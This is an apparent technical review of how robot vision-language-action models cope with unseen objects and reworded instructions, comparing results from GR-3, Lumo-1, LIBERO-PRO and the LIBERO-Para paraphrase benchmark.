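# Robustness of Embodied Instruction-Following Agents to Unseen Objects and Paraphrased Instructions

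## Instruction-following robots, and what counts as a new object or a new wording

Embodied instruction following means getting a robot or simulated body to carry out a request made in ordinary language. The agent sees a scene through cameras, receives an instruction such as "put carrot on plate", and has to produce the movements to do it. Most current systems learn from recorded examples, which cover a limited set of objects and often only one wording per task. This report examines how agents perform when an object is unfamiliar or a familiar request is worded differently.

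Very small changes in wording can cause failure. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) tested whether π0.5, a robot-control model from the company Physical Intelligence, could turn on a simulated stove, using 50 starting layouts per phrase. With the same appliance, arm and network, the model succeeded in 100% of attempts when the instruction was "switch on the stove" and 2% when it was "switch on the hot plate".

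### How the agents are built

π0.5 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Its builders started from a vision-language model, which had already learned from large amounts of text and pictures how words go with images, and trained it further to control a robot. That pretrained part is the backbone. Much of the appeal of the design lies there, since a backbone that can recognise a hot plate in a photograph ought to help a robot find one on a table.

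A VLA has to convert its backbone's output, which is text or internal representations, into motor commands. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Para*, a benchmark of reworded instructions, sort current VLAs by how they do this. The early ones generate actions one discrete token at a time, as a language model generates words. Some later ones predict a whole chunk of movement in a single pass. π0.5 belongs to a family that attaches a separate network, the action expert, to a backbone with billions of parameters. Much smaller designs, with under a billion parameters in total, feed the backbone's representations to a compact output network or add learnable tokens for each type of robot.

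The action expert in π0.5 uses a method called flow matching, which Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, set out in their analysis of the model. Training takes a movement that a human demonstrated and blends it with random noise:

blend = (1 − t) × noise + t × movement, for some t between 0 and 1.

The network takes the blend, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict the difference between the movement and the noise, which gives the direction from the noise to the movement. When the robot is at work, it has no demonstrated movement to blend in, so the expert starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps until it reaches a movement.

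These robots learn by imitation. A person steers the robot by remote control, and each recording of a task done correctly, paired with an instruction, is a demonstration. Training adjusts the network until its output at each moment is close to what the person did at that moment. The result is a policy, which maps what the robot sees and is told to what it does. The training score depends only on how closely the policy matches the recorded movements, so a policy that ignores the instruction scores as well as one that uses it if their movements match equally closely.

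Recording demonstrations takes a lot of labour, so engineers usually have little data for the last stage of training, in which they fine-tune a general model for a particular kitchen or workbench. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the simulated benchmark that contains the stove, supplies 50 demonstrations per task. The version of π0.5 in the stove example was fine-tuned on forty of the tasks, which means at most 2,000 recordings and forty sentences. The wording paired with a task's demonstrations is its canonical instruction. LIBERO's standard evaluation reuses this wording, as Kim and colleagues point out, so a high score shows that a policy can handle new placements of the objects, but doesn't show what it would do with any other sentence.

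### What can be new about an object

Robotics papers use "new object" to mean several different things, and a robot may handle one of them but fail at another. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful way to sort them. It starts with a task the robot should be able to do and classifies each change to that task by whether it also changes the opening camera image, the instruction, or the movements an expert would make. This gives 22 kinds of change. The table below applies the same three questions to the cases that matter most here.

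| What is new | Example | Image changes | Instruction changes | Required movement changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The same carrot in another colour | Yes | No | No |
| Instance of a known category | A taller mug than the familiar one | Yes | No | Usually |
| Category | A zucchini in place of a carrot | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Name | "Hot plate" for the stove | No | Yes | No |
| Position | The carrot at the far end of the table | Yes | No | Yes |
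| Room | Another kitchen | Yes | No | Depends on the layout |

An object instance is one particular thing, such as this red mug, while a category is a kind of thing, such as mugs. A new instance mainly tests vision and grasping, because the word for it is already familiar. Failure on a new category is harder to interpret, because its name is also new. If the robot fails to pick up the zucchini, the cause may be the unfamiliar shape or the unfamiliar word. Separating the two requires a further trial, such as one that describes the object by its colour. The stove example shows that a word can cause a task to fail even when no object is new.

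Whether something is new also depends on which training data it is compared with. A zucchini may be missing from the demonstrations used for fine-tuning but appear in the much larger robot dataset used before that, or in thousands of the pictures used to train the backbone. Gao and colleagues admit that novelty is hard to define relative to a large dataset, which is partly why they define each change against a single base task. Watts and Cui use a stricter and cruder rule for some of their tasks, counting a task as familiar only if every noun in its canonical instruction occurs in the language of the training data. Because the rule is based only on words, a task could count as unfamiliar even if its object appears, unnamed, in the background of many training videos.

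Papers often group new positions and new rooms with new objects under generalisation, but these are different changes. Moving a carrot along the table changes the reach required but not the object. A new room changes the background and furniture, and may also introduce unfamiliar objects. An "unseen" score is therefore evidence about new objects only if the experiment included unfamiliar ones.

### Paraphrases, changed tasks and the cases in between

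A paraphrase is a different wording of an instruction with the same intended outcome in the same scene. If the outcome differs, the task has changed. The size of the edit is a poor guide to whether the task has changed. "Pick carrot" and "pick knife" differ by only one word but require different actions. "Go to the stove and turn it on" is a paraphrase of "turn on the stove", even though the wording is quite different.

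The definition mentions the scene because the same change of wording can be a paraphrase in one scene and ambiguous in another. If the training sentence said "wine bottle", then "bottle" is a fair paraphrase when there is one bottle on the table. When there are two, the request is ambiguous, and a robot that fetches the other bottle has done nothing wrong. Watts and Cui met this problem in LIBERO with general nouns such as "bottle" and "stand". They discarded a comparison when the ambiguous phrase did worse, because ambiguity can explain that result, but kept it when the ambiguous phrase did better, because ambiguity can hardly explain an improvement.

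Indirect requests are harder to classify as paraphrases. Kim and colleagues' paraphrases of "turn on the stove" range from "fire up the stove" to less direct wordings such as "could you turn on the stove?", "I need the stove turned on", "is the stove heating up?" and "the stove is still off". They call the last one a hint. Read literally, it only reports that the stove is off. It becomes a paraphrase only if the listener assumes that the speaker wants the stove on, which is a safe assumption in a test where every sentence is a command. In a real kitchen, someone about to leave might say it because they are relieved that the stove is off. A failure on a hint is therefore weaker evidence of a defect than a failure on "hot plate". Kim and colleagues did exclude some rewordings because they changed the request, such as a switch from singular to plural, which can alter how many objects the robot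 should move.

Chen and colleagues use two terms that cover both words and scenes. For a scene s and an instruction ℓ, A(s, ℓ) is the action that the task requires. This includes the target, the goal and their locations, but not incidental differences in how the arm carries out the action. Changing the scene, the instruction or both gives s′ and ℓ′.

- If A(s′, ℓ′) is the same as A(s, ℓ), the change is a nuisance change. Paraphrases belong here, and so does a new colour on a familiar object.
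- If A(s′, ℓ′) is different, the change is a counterfactual change. Examples are two objects trading places under the same instruction, or a request for a different goal.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) uses "counterfactual" more narrowly, to describe a different instruction that the robot could carry out in an unchanged LIBERO scene. Such cases are also counterfactual in the wider sense, which this report uses from here on.

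The distinction matters because a policy can pass a nuisance test without changing its behavior. A robot that ignored language and inferred its task from the picture alone would pass every paraphrase test in scenes that made the task obvious. Only a counterfactual change would show that it was ignoring the instructions.

A repainted bowl is a nuisance change, but it is debatable whether a much taller bottle is one too, because it needs a different grasp. Chen and colleagues say only that the familiar action "can remain valid" when an object's appearance changes. Small shifts in position are just as hard to classify. Moving the target by 10 cm requires an adjusted reach, yet they treat it as a case where the familiar behaviour may still succeed.

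### The test beds

Most of the evidence on wording comes from LIBERO. Liu and colleagues designed it to study how robots learn one task after another, and its present use as a general examination for VLAs came later. It has 130 simulated tabletop tasks. The simulator decides success by checking logical conditions, for example that the bowl is on the plate or the drawer is open, so nobody has to judge a video. Four suites appear again and again:

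- **Spatial** has ten tasks, all of which ask for a bowl on a plate. There are two identical bowls, and the instruction picks one out by its location.
- **Object** has ten pick-and-place tasks, each with a different object to move.
- **Goal** has ten tasks with the same objects in fixed positions, so that only the requested result differs.
- **Long** has ten tasks with more steps. It comes from a larger set of 100, and the other 90 go by the name LIBERO-90.

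Goal is the important suite for this subject because all ten of its tasks begin from the same state, so the robot has to rely on the instruction to tell them apart. The instructions ask it to put the bowl on the plate, on the stove or on top of the cabinet; to put the wine bottle on the rack or on the cabinet; to put the cream cheese in the bowl; to push the plate to the front of the stove; to open the middle drawer; to open the top drawer and put the bowl inside; and to turn on the stove. Chen and colleagues note that in the other suites the layout usually identifies the task as well as the instruction does. A policy that still succeeds on Object when the instructions are paraphrased may therefore be identifying the task from the layout, so the same result on Goal would be stronger evidence of robustness to paraphrasing.

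The original 2023 LIBERO experiments gave an early sign that policies might treat instructions as little more than labels. Policies given a pretrained encoding of the full task description did no better than policies given an encoding of a bare task identifier. Those networks were far smaller than today's VLAs and learned their tasks in sequence, so the result does not carry over directly, but it is consistent with what happened with the stove.

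SIMPLER uses simulation to test policies trained on real robots. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) placed photographs of the real background behind simulated objects, copied real textures onto those objects, and tuned the simulated arm until it traced recorded movements accurately. They then ran the same policies in simulation and on real robots. On tasks with a Google robot, the correlation between simulated and real success averaged 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Their other set-up reproduces BridgeData V2, a collection of real demonstrations with a small arm called the WidowX. There, the simulated and real results ranked the policies in the same order on all tasks but one.

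That supports using SIMPLER to compare policies, but its absolute success rates are less trustworthy. One policy, Octo-Base, scored 0% with the simulator's original rendering of the robot arm and 29.3% after Li and colleagues adjusted the arm's colours. The benchmark comes with four Bridge tasks, which *GIFT* (2026) lists as putting a spoon on a towel, a carrot on a plate, a green block on a yellow one and an eggplant in a yellow basket. Each task has 24 trials, so one trial changes its success rate by about four percentage points, and some researchers repeat every trial several times to reduce the noise. Watts and Cui built sixteen more tasks from the benchmark's parts, but the comparison with real robots does not cover them.

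*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) is older and tested new wording from the start. It puts a simulated arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a button, a switch and three coloured blocks. It has 34 tasks and over 400 instructions written by crowd workers, about a dozen per task, and the test instructions do not appear in training. The main test uses 1,000 chains of five instructions, and the robot moves on to the next instruction only if it has completed the current one. The best baseline in 2021 completed all five instructions in 0.08% of chains. By 2026, a conventionally trained policy in experiments by Chen and colleagues did so in 58%.

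CALVIN provides limited evidence about new wordings and new objects. Every test sentence is new, so there are no scores on familiar wording for comparison, and a failed chain may be due as much to a fumbled grasp as to an unfamiliar phrase. Its hardest setting trains the robot in three versions of the desk and tests it in a fourth, where the textures are different and the door, drawer, button and switch have moved. All four were also present in training, so this setting tests new surroundings rather than new objects.

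ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household chores, did much to establish the practice of reporting "seen" and "unseen" scores. In *ALFRED*, Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019) used "unseen" to mean unseen rooms, but these also contain new variants of known object categories, so the score reflects both changes. The first baseline had a success rate of 0.4% in the unseen test rooms, and Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *LACMA*, reached only 9.2% with a single network trained end to end. Systems with separate components for language, mapping and movement did much better. Prompter, from 2022, reached 45.3%, and *RePlan-Bot* (2026) reports 47.6% with step-by-step instructions. End-to-end networks had scored higher in seen rooms, but Yang and colleagues found that existing models could achieve a high success rate there without receiving any instruction.

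## Trials with objects absent from training

To test a robot on new objects, engineers can keep some objects out of its training recordings, put several of them on a table and ask for one by name. ByteDance did this in 2025 with GR-3, a VLA with four billion parameters that controls a two-armed robot on a wheeled base. The robot had to put the named object into a container. In *GR-3 Technical Report*, Cheang, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted how often the robot went for the right object and how often it finished the task. Astribot, a robot maker, later used the same test design for its own model.

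### GR-3 and its 45 unseen objects

Human operators recorded about 35,000 demonstrations of this task, totaling 69 hours and using 101 objects. Each came with an instruction of the form "put A into B", where A was the object's category and B the container. ByteDance used the recordings to train three policies. The first, GR-3, was co-trained, meaning it learned simultaneously from the recordings and from a large collection of images with text, such as captions, questions about pictures and exercises in locating a named object. The second was GR-3 trained without the images and text. The third, π0 (the predecessor of π0.5), had already learned from a large body of other robot data before ByteDance fine-tuned it on the recordings.

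The tests had four settings. In the Basic setting, the robot worked in a familiar room with 54 objects from training, six on the table at a time. For Unseen Environments, the testers moved the same objects to a checkout counter, a meeting room, a desk and a break room. Unseen Instructions used requests that needed some interpretation, such as "put the animal with tentacles into the carton". Unseen Objects used 45 objects absent from the robot recordings, in nine groups of five. More than 70% of them came from categories also missing from the recordings, so the robot usually had to handle a new word as well as a new shape.

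The instruction-following rate is the share of rollouts in which the robot approaches the requested object, whether or not it picks the object up. The success rate is the share in which that object ends up in the container.

On the unseen objects, GR-3 had a success rate of 57.8% and π0 had 40%. These rates correspond to 26 and 18 successes out of 45, which suggests that each object was tried once. The gap was wider on the unseen instructions, 77.1% to 40%. GR-3 also did better than π0 with familiar objects on both measures, and its performance dropped only slightly in the new rooms.

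The version of GR-3 trained without images and text did about as well as the full version with familiar objects, but much worse with unseen ones, where it also fell behind π0. This is good evidence that knowledge learned from pictures can carry over to controlling the arm. A pretrained backbone was not enough by itself, since both versions started from the same one. The weaker version may have lost some of what the backbone had learned while it trained on robot recordings alone. Cheang and colleagues suspect that π0's earlier training on many kinds of robot helped it outperform this version.

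ByteDance then trained GR-3 further on human demonstrations with the 45 objects, collected without a robot. People wearing virtual-reality headsets moved each object up to ten times while the equipment recorded video and the path of their hands, producing 450 recordings that totaled about half an hour. After this training, GR-3's success rate on the 45 objects rose to 86.7% (39 of 45), with no clear loss on familiar ones. Because the objects were no longer new to the policy, the 86.7% reflects how quickly it can learn about an object, and its success rate on unfamiliar objects is still 57.8%.

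### Three ways to fail, and what each measure detects

A robot that leaves the requested object, such as a whisk, on the table may have failed in one of three ways. The policy may not link the word "whisk" to the object. It may have the information to locate the whisk but send the arm to something else, perhaps because the other object is closer or because a similar scene in training called for a different movement. Or the arm may reach the whisk but fail to grasp it, or drop it while moving it.

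The success rate falls in all three cases, so on its own it can't tell them apart. The instruction-following rate falls in the first two but not the third. Astribot made use of this in *Mind to Hand* (2025), its report on a model called Lumo-1, by dividing one rate by the other:

success rate ÷ instruction-following rate = share of correct approaches that end in success.

Two robots with the same success rate can need different improvements. Suppose both succeed in 40% of rollouts. One approaches the right object in 45% of rollouts and completes the task in 89% of those cases, so it needs to get better at matching words with objects. The other approaches the right object in 90% of rollouts but completes the task in only 44% of those cases, so it needs to get better at grasping.

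| Failure | Instruction-following rate | Success rate | Success ÷ instruction following | Check that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link between the name and the object | Falls | Falls | Little change | Have the backbone mark the named object in the image |
| Arm goes to another object despite a correct link | Falls | Falls | Little change | Compare the backbone's mark with the arm's path |
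| Failed grasp, or a drop | No change | Falls | Falls | None needed |

The last column is needed because neither rate separates the first two failures, both of which look like an arm going to the wrong object. Lumo-1 allows the extra check because, in its full reasoning mode, it writes out which object it should pick up and draws a box around it before the arm moves. A box around the wrong object shows that the model matched the word to the wrong object. If the box is right but the arm goes elsewhere, the error arose after the model identified the object.

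GR-3's other experiments probably include both kinds of failure. In a table-clearing task, π0 could not tell forks from spoons, which suggests it had not linked the names to the objects. When told to put an object somewhere unusual, such as a fork in the rubbish bin, π0 put it in the container that had gone with that object in training. It had trained with both the fork and the bin, so it probably followed a habit instead of the instruction. Across all the table-clearing instructions, π0 succeeded 53.8% of the time and GR-3 97.5%. Most of the objects were familiar, so a robot can choose the wrong container even when no object is new.

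In another GR-3 task, the robot had to put a garment on a hanger and hang it on a drying rack. It did not have to choose between named objects, so new garments tested almost nothing but its ability to handle them. The robot completed an average of 86.7% of the steps with six garments from training and 75.8% with four new ones. That drop is fairly small, given that two of the new garments had short sleeves and every garment in training had long ones. Cheang and colleagues say elsewhere that GR-3 "struggles with grasping objects with unseen shapes", but cloth may be a forgiving case because a shirt has no fixed shape.

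Both rates should also be compared with chance. A robot that ignores the name and picks an object at random will approach the right one 20% of the time with five objects and 17% with six. Guessing is therefore slightly more likely to succeed in GR-3's Unseen Objects setting, which has five objects, than in Basic, which has six. An advantage of the Unseen Objects setting is that all five objects were new, so a policy could not have found the whisk by elimination, as it could if it knew the names of the other four.

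The ratio used for Lumo-1 is a poor basis for comparing policies because it counts only the objects that each policy went to correctly, and these differ between policies. A policy that recognises only bottles and cans, which are easy to hold, may have a better ratio than one that also recognises whisks and tries to pick them up. A fair comparison of grasping would use only the objects that both policies approached correctly.

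### Lumo-1 and its 105 unseen objects

Astribot ran a larger trial, with 105 unseen objects in 21 groups of five, and tested each group in two layouts. It compared Lumo-1 at three stages of training with π0, which it had fine-tuned on its own pick-and-place recordings. The first stage trained the backbone further on images and text chosen for robotics, the second added recordings from several types of robot, and the third added demonstrations paired with written reasoning about what to do. For the comparison, Astribot also trained the versions from the first two stages on pick-and-place recordings so that they could do the task.

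The final version of Lumo-1 did best in all four settings, which were modelled on GR-3's. π0 did poorly on unseen objects and unseen instructions. *Mind to Hand* attributes this to overfitting and to the backbone losing knowledge during π0's extensive training on robot movements. This is nearly the opposite of ByteDance's suggestion that the same training explains why π0 beat one version of GR-3. Both explanations could be right if training on many robots improves grasping but damages the model's ability to link words to objects.

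The results from Lumo-1's training stages fit that explanation. After the second stage, which used recordings from many robots, correct approaches to unseen objects ended in success more often than after the first. The same was true in unseen rooms, where the share rose from 87% to 93%. On unseen instructions, however, the second-stage model did worse than the first-stage model. Images and text made up only about 6% of the training data in the second stage, and the developers think this weakened the model's grasp of meaning. Performance recovered after the third stage. A single success rate would have hidden much of this, because a gain in handling can offset a loss in understanding.

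Lumo-1's instruction-following rates are not directly comparable with GR-3's. In ByteDance's trial, the robot chose from the full group of objects every time. Astribot's robot continued until all five objects were in the container, at least in the trials with familiar objects, so there were fewer objects to choose from as the trial went on. If each requested object leaves the table before the next request, a robot that picks at random will be right one time in five, then one in four, and so on until only one object is left, for an average of 46%. An instruction-following rate of 60% would therefore mean much less under this procedure than with the full group on the table every time. This does not affect the comparison between Lumo-1 and π0, which faced the same procedure.

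### A new appearance in the usual place

Changing an object's appearance is much easier in simulation. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered the colour, texture or size of objects in the four LIBERO suites without changing the instruction, goal or starting positions. In a separate test, they moved the objects instead. They ran 50 rollouts per task with π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA, an open-source model with about seven billion parameters. Each cell below gives the average success rates (%) for the original task, changed appearance and moved objects, in that order.

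| Suite | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 98 / 96 / 0 | 92 / 94 / 0 | 97 / 97 / 38 |
| Spatial | 98 / 97 / 0 | 97 / 95 / 0 | 98 / 97 / 20 |
| Object | 99 / 98 / 0 | 98 / 94 / 2 | 98 / 98 / 17 |
| Long | 93 / 91 / 0 | 82 / 79 / 0 | 93 / 92 / 8 |

OpenVLA's 91% on Long and π0's 2% on Object are averages calculated from the results for individual tasks, because the published averages, 81% and 0%, do not match those results.

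Changing the appearance of the objects made very little difference. No average success rate fell by more than four percentage points, and π0.5 never lost more than four points on any single task. Other models had a few larger drops on single tasks. For example, OpenVLA's success rate at putting two moka pots on the stove fell from 92% to 64%. From these results alone, the models would seem to cope with new-looking objects far better than GR-3 coped with its 45 unseen ones.

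They don't show that, because the LIBERO-PRO test requires much less. The object looks new but keeps its name, so the policy has no new word to connect with it. The object also stays in its usual place, so a policy that had memorised the arm's route could pick it up while barely using the camera. In GR-3's trial, a memorised route would lead to the right object about one time in five, and the grasp would still have to suit an unfamiliar shape.

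The results for moved objects suggest that memorised routes are a large part of the explanation. OpenVLA's success rate fell from nearly perfect to zero on all forty tasks. That isn't conclusive, since a robot might see where the object has gone but be unable to produce the new movement. Stronger evidence comes from trials in which Zhou and colleagues replaced the target with an unrelated object or removed it, and the arm still followed nearly the same path. The project's page, *LIBERO PRO*, describes a case in which alphabet soup replaced salad dressing and the robot picked up the soup as if nothing had changed. Zhou and colleagues call the models' apparent stability under changes to objects "illusory robustness".

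That is a reasonable description of OpenVLA and π0, but it is a little too sweeping for π0.5, which could evidently adjust to some moves and not to others. In the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded in 88% to 98% of rollouts on four of the ten tasks with moved objects and in none on the other six. The missing-target test also has a problem, because these policies had only seen recordings in which the requested object was present, and none in which a robot declined to act. When training GR-3, ByteDance sometimes replaced the correct instruction with an impossible one and taught the model to mark it as invalid. In its table-clearing trials, a request for an absent object counted as a success only if the robot left everything alone for ten seconds, and GR-3 managed this. Grabbing the soup is still a failure, but it may reflect the training examples as much as the model's ability to recognise soup.

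A change of appearance is still worth testing, because a kitchen robot that stops working when someone buys a red kettle has a serious problem. Passing the test shows that a new look does not disrupt a familiar movement, but it doesn't show that the robot could find the kettle.

### Developers' reports from 2026

Robots have become more capable since these trials, but three prominent developers have focused more on demonstrating new skills than on measuring how often their robots succeed with held-out objects.

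Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026) introduced a successor to π0.5 and described its first attempts to use an air fryer, a task for which the company had not collected demonstrations. Told to "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company later used those spoken instructions to train a separate model to produce the steps, so the robot could work without a coach. This test is harder than putting an unfamiliar toy in a box because the robot has to operate the new object as well as move it. But it is a single case and does not give a success rate over a set of unseen objects.

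The page for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, a model from 2025, gives a progress score of 0.83 for conditions like those in training, 0.81 for visual changes, 0.76 for new instructions, 0.70 for new tasks and 0.54 for changes that call for different movements. No category is reserved for new objects. A new object can change the image, the instruction and the required movement, so its effect may be spread over several of these scores. The low score for new movements is consistent with ByteDance's remark that unfamiliar shapes are hard to grasp. The announcement of the next generation, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), describes a humanoid that walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf, but gives no success rate for held-out objects.

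In *Робот сообразил использовать банан вместо щетки*, an article for the Russian science outlet N + 1, Фокин (2026) reports that engineers trained GEN-1.5, a model from the American start-up Generalist AI, to sweep a cube into a bowl with a brush. The training used five minutes of demonstrations. When the engineers replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept with the banana. When given a scoop, it lifted the cube and tipped it into the bowl. After brief training on opening jars, it could also open unfamiliar bottles, changing its grip to suit their shape.

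These results concern the third kind of failure, in grasping and handling. The engineers showed the robot what to do instead of asking for an object by name, so the trials did not test whether it could connect the word "banana" with the fruit. GEN-1.5 succeeded on average in 59% of attempts after a single demonstration and in 83% after brief training on about 50 demonstrations. Those averages cover its manipulation tasks in general, such as opening zips and taking banknotes out of a wallet, and are not scores for new objects. Tests with substitutes can also be hard to interpret. The robot that picked up soup instead of salad dressing and the one that used the banana both carried on with the wrong object, yet the soup counted as evidence of memorisation and the banana counts as improvisation. The banana is more impressive because it can do a brush's job and because the robot changed its movements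 when it got a scoop.

### What "unseen" means for a pretrained backbone

After the air-fryer trial, Physical Intelligence searched its training data to find where its model had learned what an air fryer was. The data were so large that this took a lot of work. The company found two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in a home, along with some material from a public robot dataset. These examples looked quite different from the new task, so the robot had certainly not replayed them. But the model had seen air fryers before, and the company learned this only through the search. Few developers describe such a search, and when a model is trained on data from many sources, they may often call an object "unseen" because nobody remembers recording it.

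The GR-3 trials use "unseen" more narrowly and clearly, to mean that the 45 objects are absent from the robot recordings. The objects may still appear in the images and text used for co-training, or in the data used to train GR-3's backbone, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Astribot likewise describes its 105 objects as absent from "the training dataset", which presumably means the robot recordings, since Astribot also trained the backbone on about 16 million samples of images and text.

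These trials therefore test whether a robot can apply what its backbone has learned from pictures to an object it has never handled. Most household uses need this ability, since most things sold in shops also appear widely on the internet. The trials don't test whether a robot can deal with something that has no counterpart in its data, such as a newly invented tool or a part made for one factory. To test that, developers would have to use purpose-made objects with invented names and explain the names to the robot. A score of 57.8% on octopuses and whisks is little help in predicting the result.

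An object can be unseen for one model but not for another in the same comparison. ByteDance kept its 45 objects out of the recordings it made and used to fine-tune π0, but it had no control over the robot data on which Physical Intelligence had already trained π0. If that data included some of the objects, π0 had an advantage, and the true gap between the models is larger than the measured one.

The small number of trials also makes these results uncertain. With one attempt for each of 45 objects, a single lucky grasp adds 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) is 43% to 71% for GR-3's 26 successes and 27% to 55% for π0's 18. These intervals overlap, so GR-3's lead on unseen objects could be partly luck. Both models faced the same objects, so results for each object would help to settle this by showing how often only one model succeeded. The evidence is stronger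 that GR-3 improved after the headset recordings, when it had 39 successes, with an interval of 74% to 94%. Astribot used two layouts for each of 105 objects, which gives up to 210 attempts per model and an uncertainty of roughly seven to ten percentage points either way, depending on how similar the results of the two attempts with the same object are.

The success rate on unseen objects also depends on how many come from familiar categories. Over 70% of GR-3's 45 unseen objects came from new categories, so at most 13 were new instances of familiar ones. GR-3's overall success rate was 57.8%. If it succeeded with all 13, its rate on new categories was only about 41%, and if it failed with all 13, the rate could have been as high as 81%. The first case is much more likely, since objects from familiar categories should be easier.

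In both trials, the developers chose the objects and which ones shared a table. Finding the octopus among a stapler, a lemon, a shoe and a candle is much easier than finding one of five similar bottles. Developers can make a test easier without meaning to, for instance by leaving out objects their gripper can't hold. The developers in these trials also fine-tuned the competing model themselves, with less experience of it than of their own. An outside tester could remove most of these doubts at little cost by drawing objects at random from a shop's catalogue and publishing the list with both models' results for every object.

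## Benchmarks that change only the wording

When a robot fails with a new object, the cause may be the object's name, appearance or shape. Changing only the instruction rules out appearance and shape. This experiment is also easy to run in simulation, where researchers can replay the same scene with thousands of different requests. Kim and colleagues released a benchmark of this kind, LIBERO-Para, in March 2026. It contains 4,092 paraphrases of the ten instructions in LIBERO's Goal suite and leaves the scene, starting positions and success conditions unchanged. They chose Goal because a robot can tell its tasks apart only by the instruction.

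### The design of LIBERO-Para

Each paraphrase changes the wording for the object, the action, or both. The object wording can change in three ways: adding a descriptive word ("gas stove"), substituting a common synonym ("cooker"), or substituting a word that fits the context ("cooktop"). The action wording can change in ten ways. Three work on single words, for example by adding "carefully", and two restructure the sentence, as in "go to the stove and turn it on". The other five are indirect requests, ranging from "I need the stove turned on" to a hint that the stove is still off. The three object types, ten action types and their thirty combinations make 43 types, most with close to 100 paraphrases each. Almost three quarters of the paraphrases change both the object and action wording.

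The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the paraphrases in four steps. It first reworded objects and actions separately, with a prompt for each type. Under a different prompt, it checked that each rewording kept the original meaning and sounded natural. It then merged the object and action rewordings that passed, and finally it checked the merged sentences. It was not allowed to add colours, sizes or positions, and it had to reject words that might refer to something else in the scene, such as "dish", which could mean the plate or the bowl. Kim and colleagues then reviewed the results by hand.

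As a further check, 15 people judged whether the original and paraphrased instructions would lead to the same successful behaviour in the scene, using a random 5% of the benchmark (205 pairs). A majority said yes for 204 pairs, and at least 12 of the 15 said yes for 183 (89%). They disagreed mainly about indirect requests.

This check was lenient in one respect, because the judges could see the original sentence. The benchmark sometimes calls the bowl a "container", which could also describe the wine bottle in the same scene. A judge who already knows the sentence is about the bowl will hardly notice the ambiguity. A harder test would show people only the scene and the paraphrase, and ask what the robot should do.

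### Results for seven configurations

Kim and colleagues tested five models, two of them in two versions. They ran every paraphrase five times, for a total of about 143,000 rollouts. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that predicts a sequence of actions in one pass. The last two columns split the paraphrases by whether they keep the object's usual name, and "gas stove" counts as keeping it. All figures except the parameter counts are success rates (%) or differences in percentage points.

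| Model | Parameters (billions) | Original wording | All paraphrases | Drop | Object name kept | Object renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.7 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 22.8 | 89.4 | 63.8 |
| π0.5 | 3.3 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 88.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four suites | 7.5 | 96.1 | 63.7 | 32.4 | 90.4 | 39.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal only | 7.5 | 97.9 | 64.7 | 33.2 | 90.0 | 41.7 |
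| X-VLA | 0.9 | 97.8 | 62.1 | 35.7 | 80.2 | 46.1 |
| π0.5 with a frozen backbone | 3.3 | 78.6 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 30.2 |
| VLA-Adapter | 0.6 | 98.2 | 46.3 | 51.9 | 66.2 | 29.1 |

Every configuration lost at least 22.8 points when the instructions were reworded, and the score on the original wording did not predict the size of the loss. VLA-Adapter had the second-highest original score and the largest drop. Model size doesn't explain the pattern either, since X-VLA came within three points of an OpenVLA-OFT model eight times as large. VLA-Adapter was the only one of the five models with no earlier training on robot data, which may have hurt its performance, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

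Debatable paraphrases can't account for the drops. If 11% of the benchmark's paraphrases were debatable, as in the stricter human check, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had failed on all of them, it would have succeeded on about 85% of the rest. That is still 14 points below its score with the original wording.

Yin and Zhang (2026) report results similar to those above in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, with 46.8% for VLA-Adapter and 73.6% for π0.5. They also tested SmolVLA, a model with about half a billion parameters. Its success rate fell from 72.0% to 4.5%, which is below the roughly 10% expected from picking one of the ten tasks at random and carrying it out well.

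### New names for objects, and new ways of asking

Renaming the object lowered success rates more than rewording the action did. OpenVLA-OFT trained on Goal succeeded in 90.0% of rollouts when the paraphrase kept the object's name and 41.7% when it didn't. Across the seven configurations, this gap ranged from 19.8 to 51.0 percentage points. It was smallest for the frozen version of π0.5, which had the lowest success rate to begin with.

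Paraphrases that make a single change give the cleanest comparison. Averaged over the seven configurations, the success rate was 95% with the original wording, 90.8% when the paraphrase only added an adverb, 80.2% when it split the command into two steps, and 70% to 72% when it only replaced the object's name with a synonym. When a hint also renamed the object, the average fell to 30.4%.

Renaming objects usually lowers success more than rewording the action, but very indirect requests are an exception. Across the whole benchmark, success averaged 82.7% when the action wording was unchanged and about 48% for questions and hints. This 34-point drop is nearly as large as the average drop from renaming objects. It is doubtful that hints count as paraphrases, but people do talk this way at home.

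Kim and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the nature of tabletop tasks. A robot arm has only a few basic actions, and most objects are suited to only one or two of them, so a policy can often infer the action from the object. Object names vary far more, but LIBERO's Goal instructions use one fixed name for each object.

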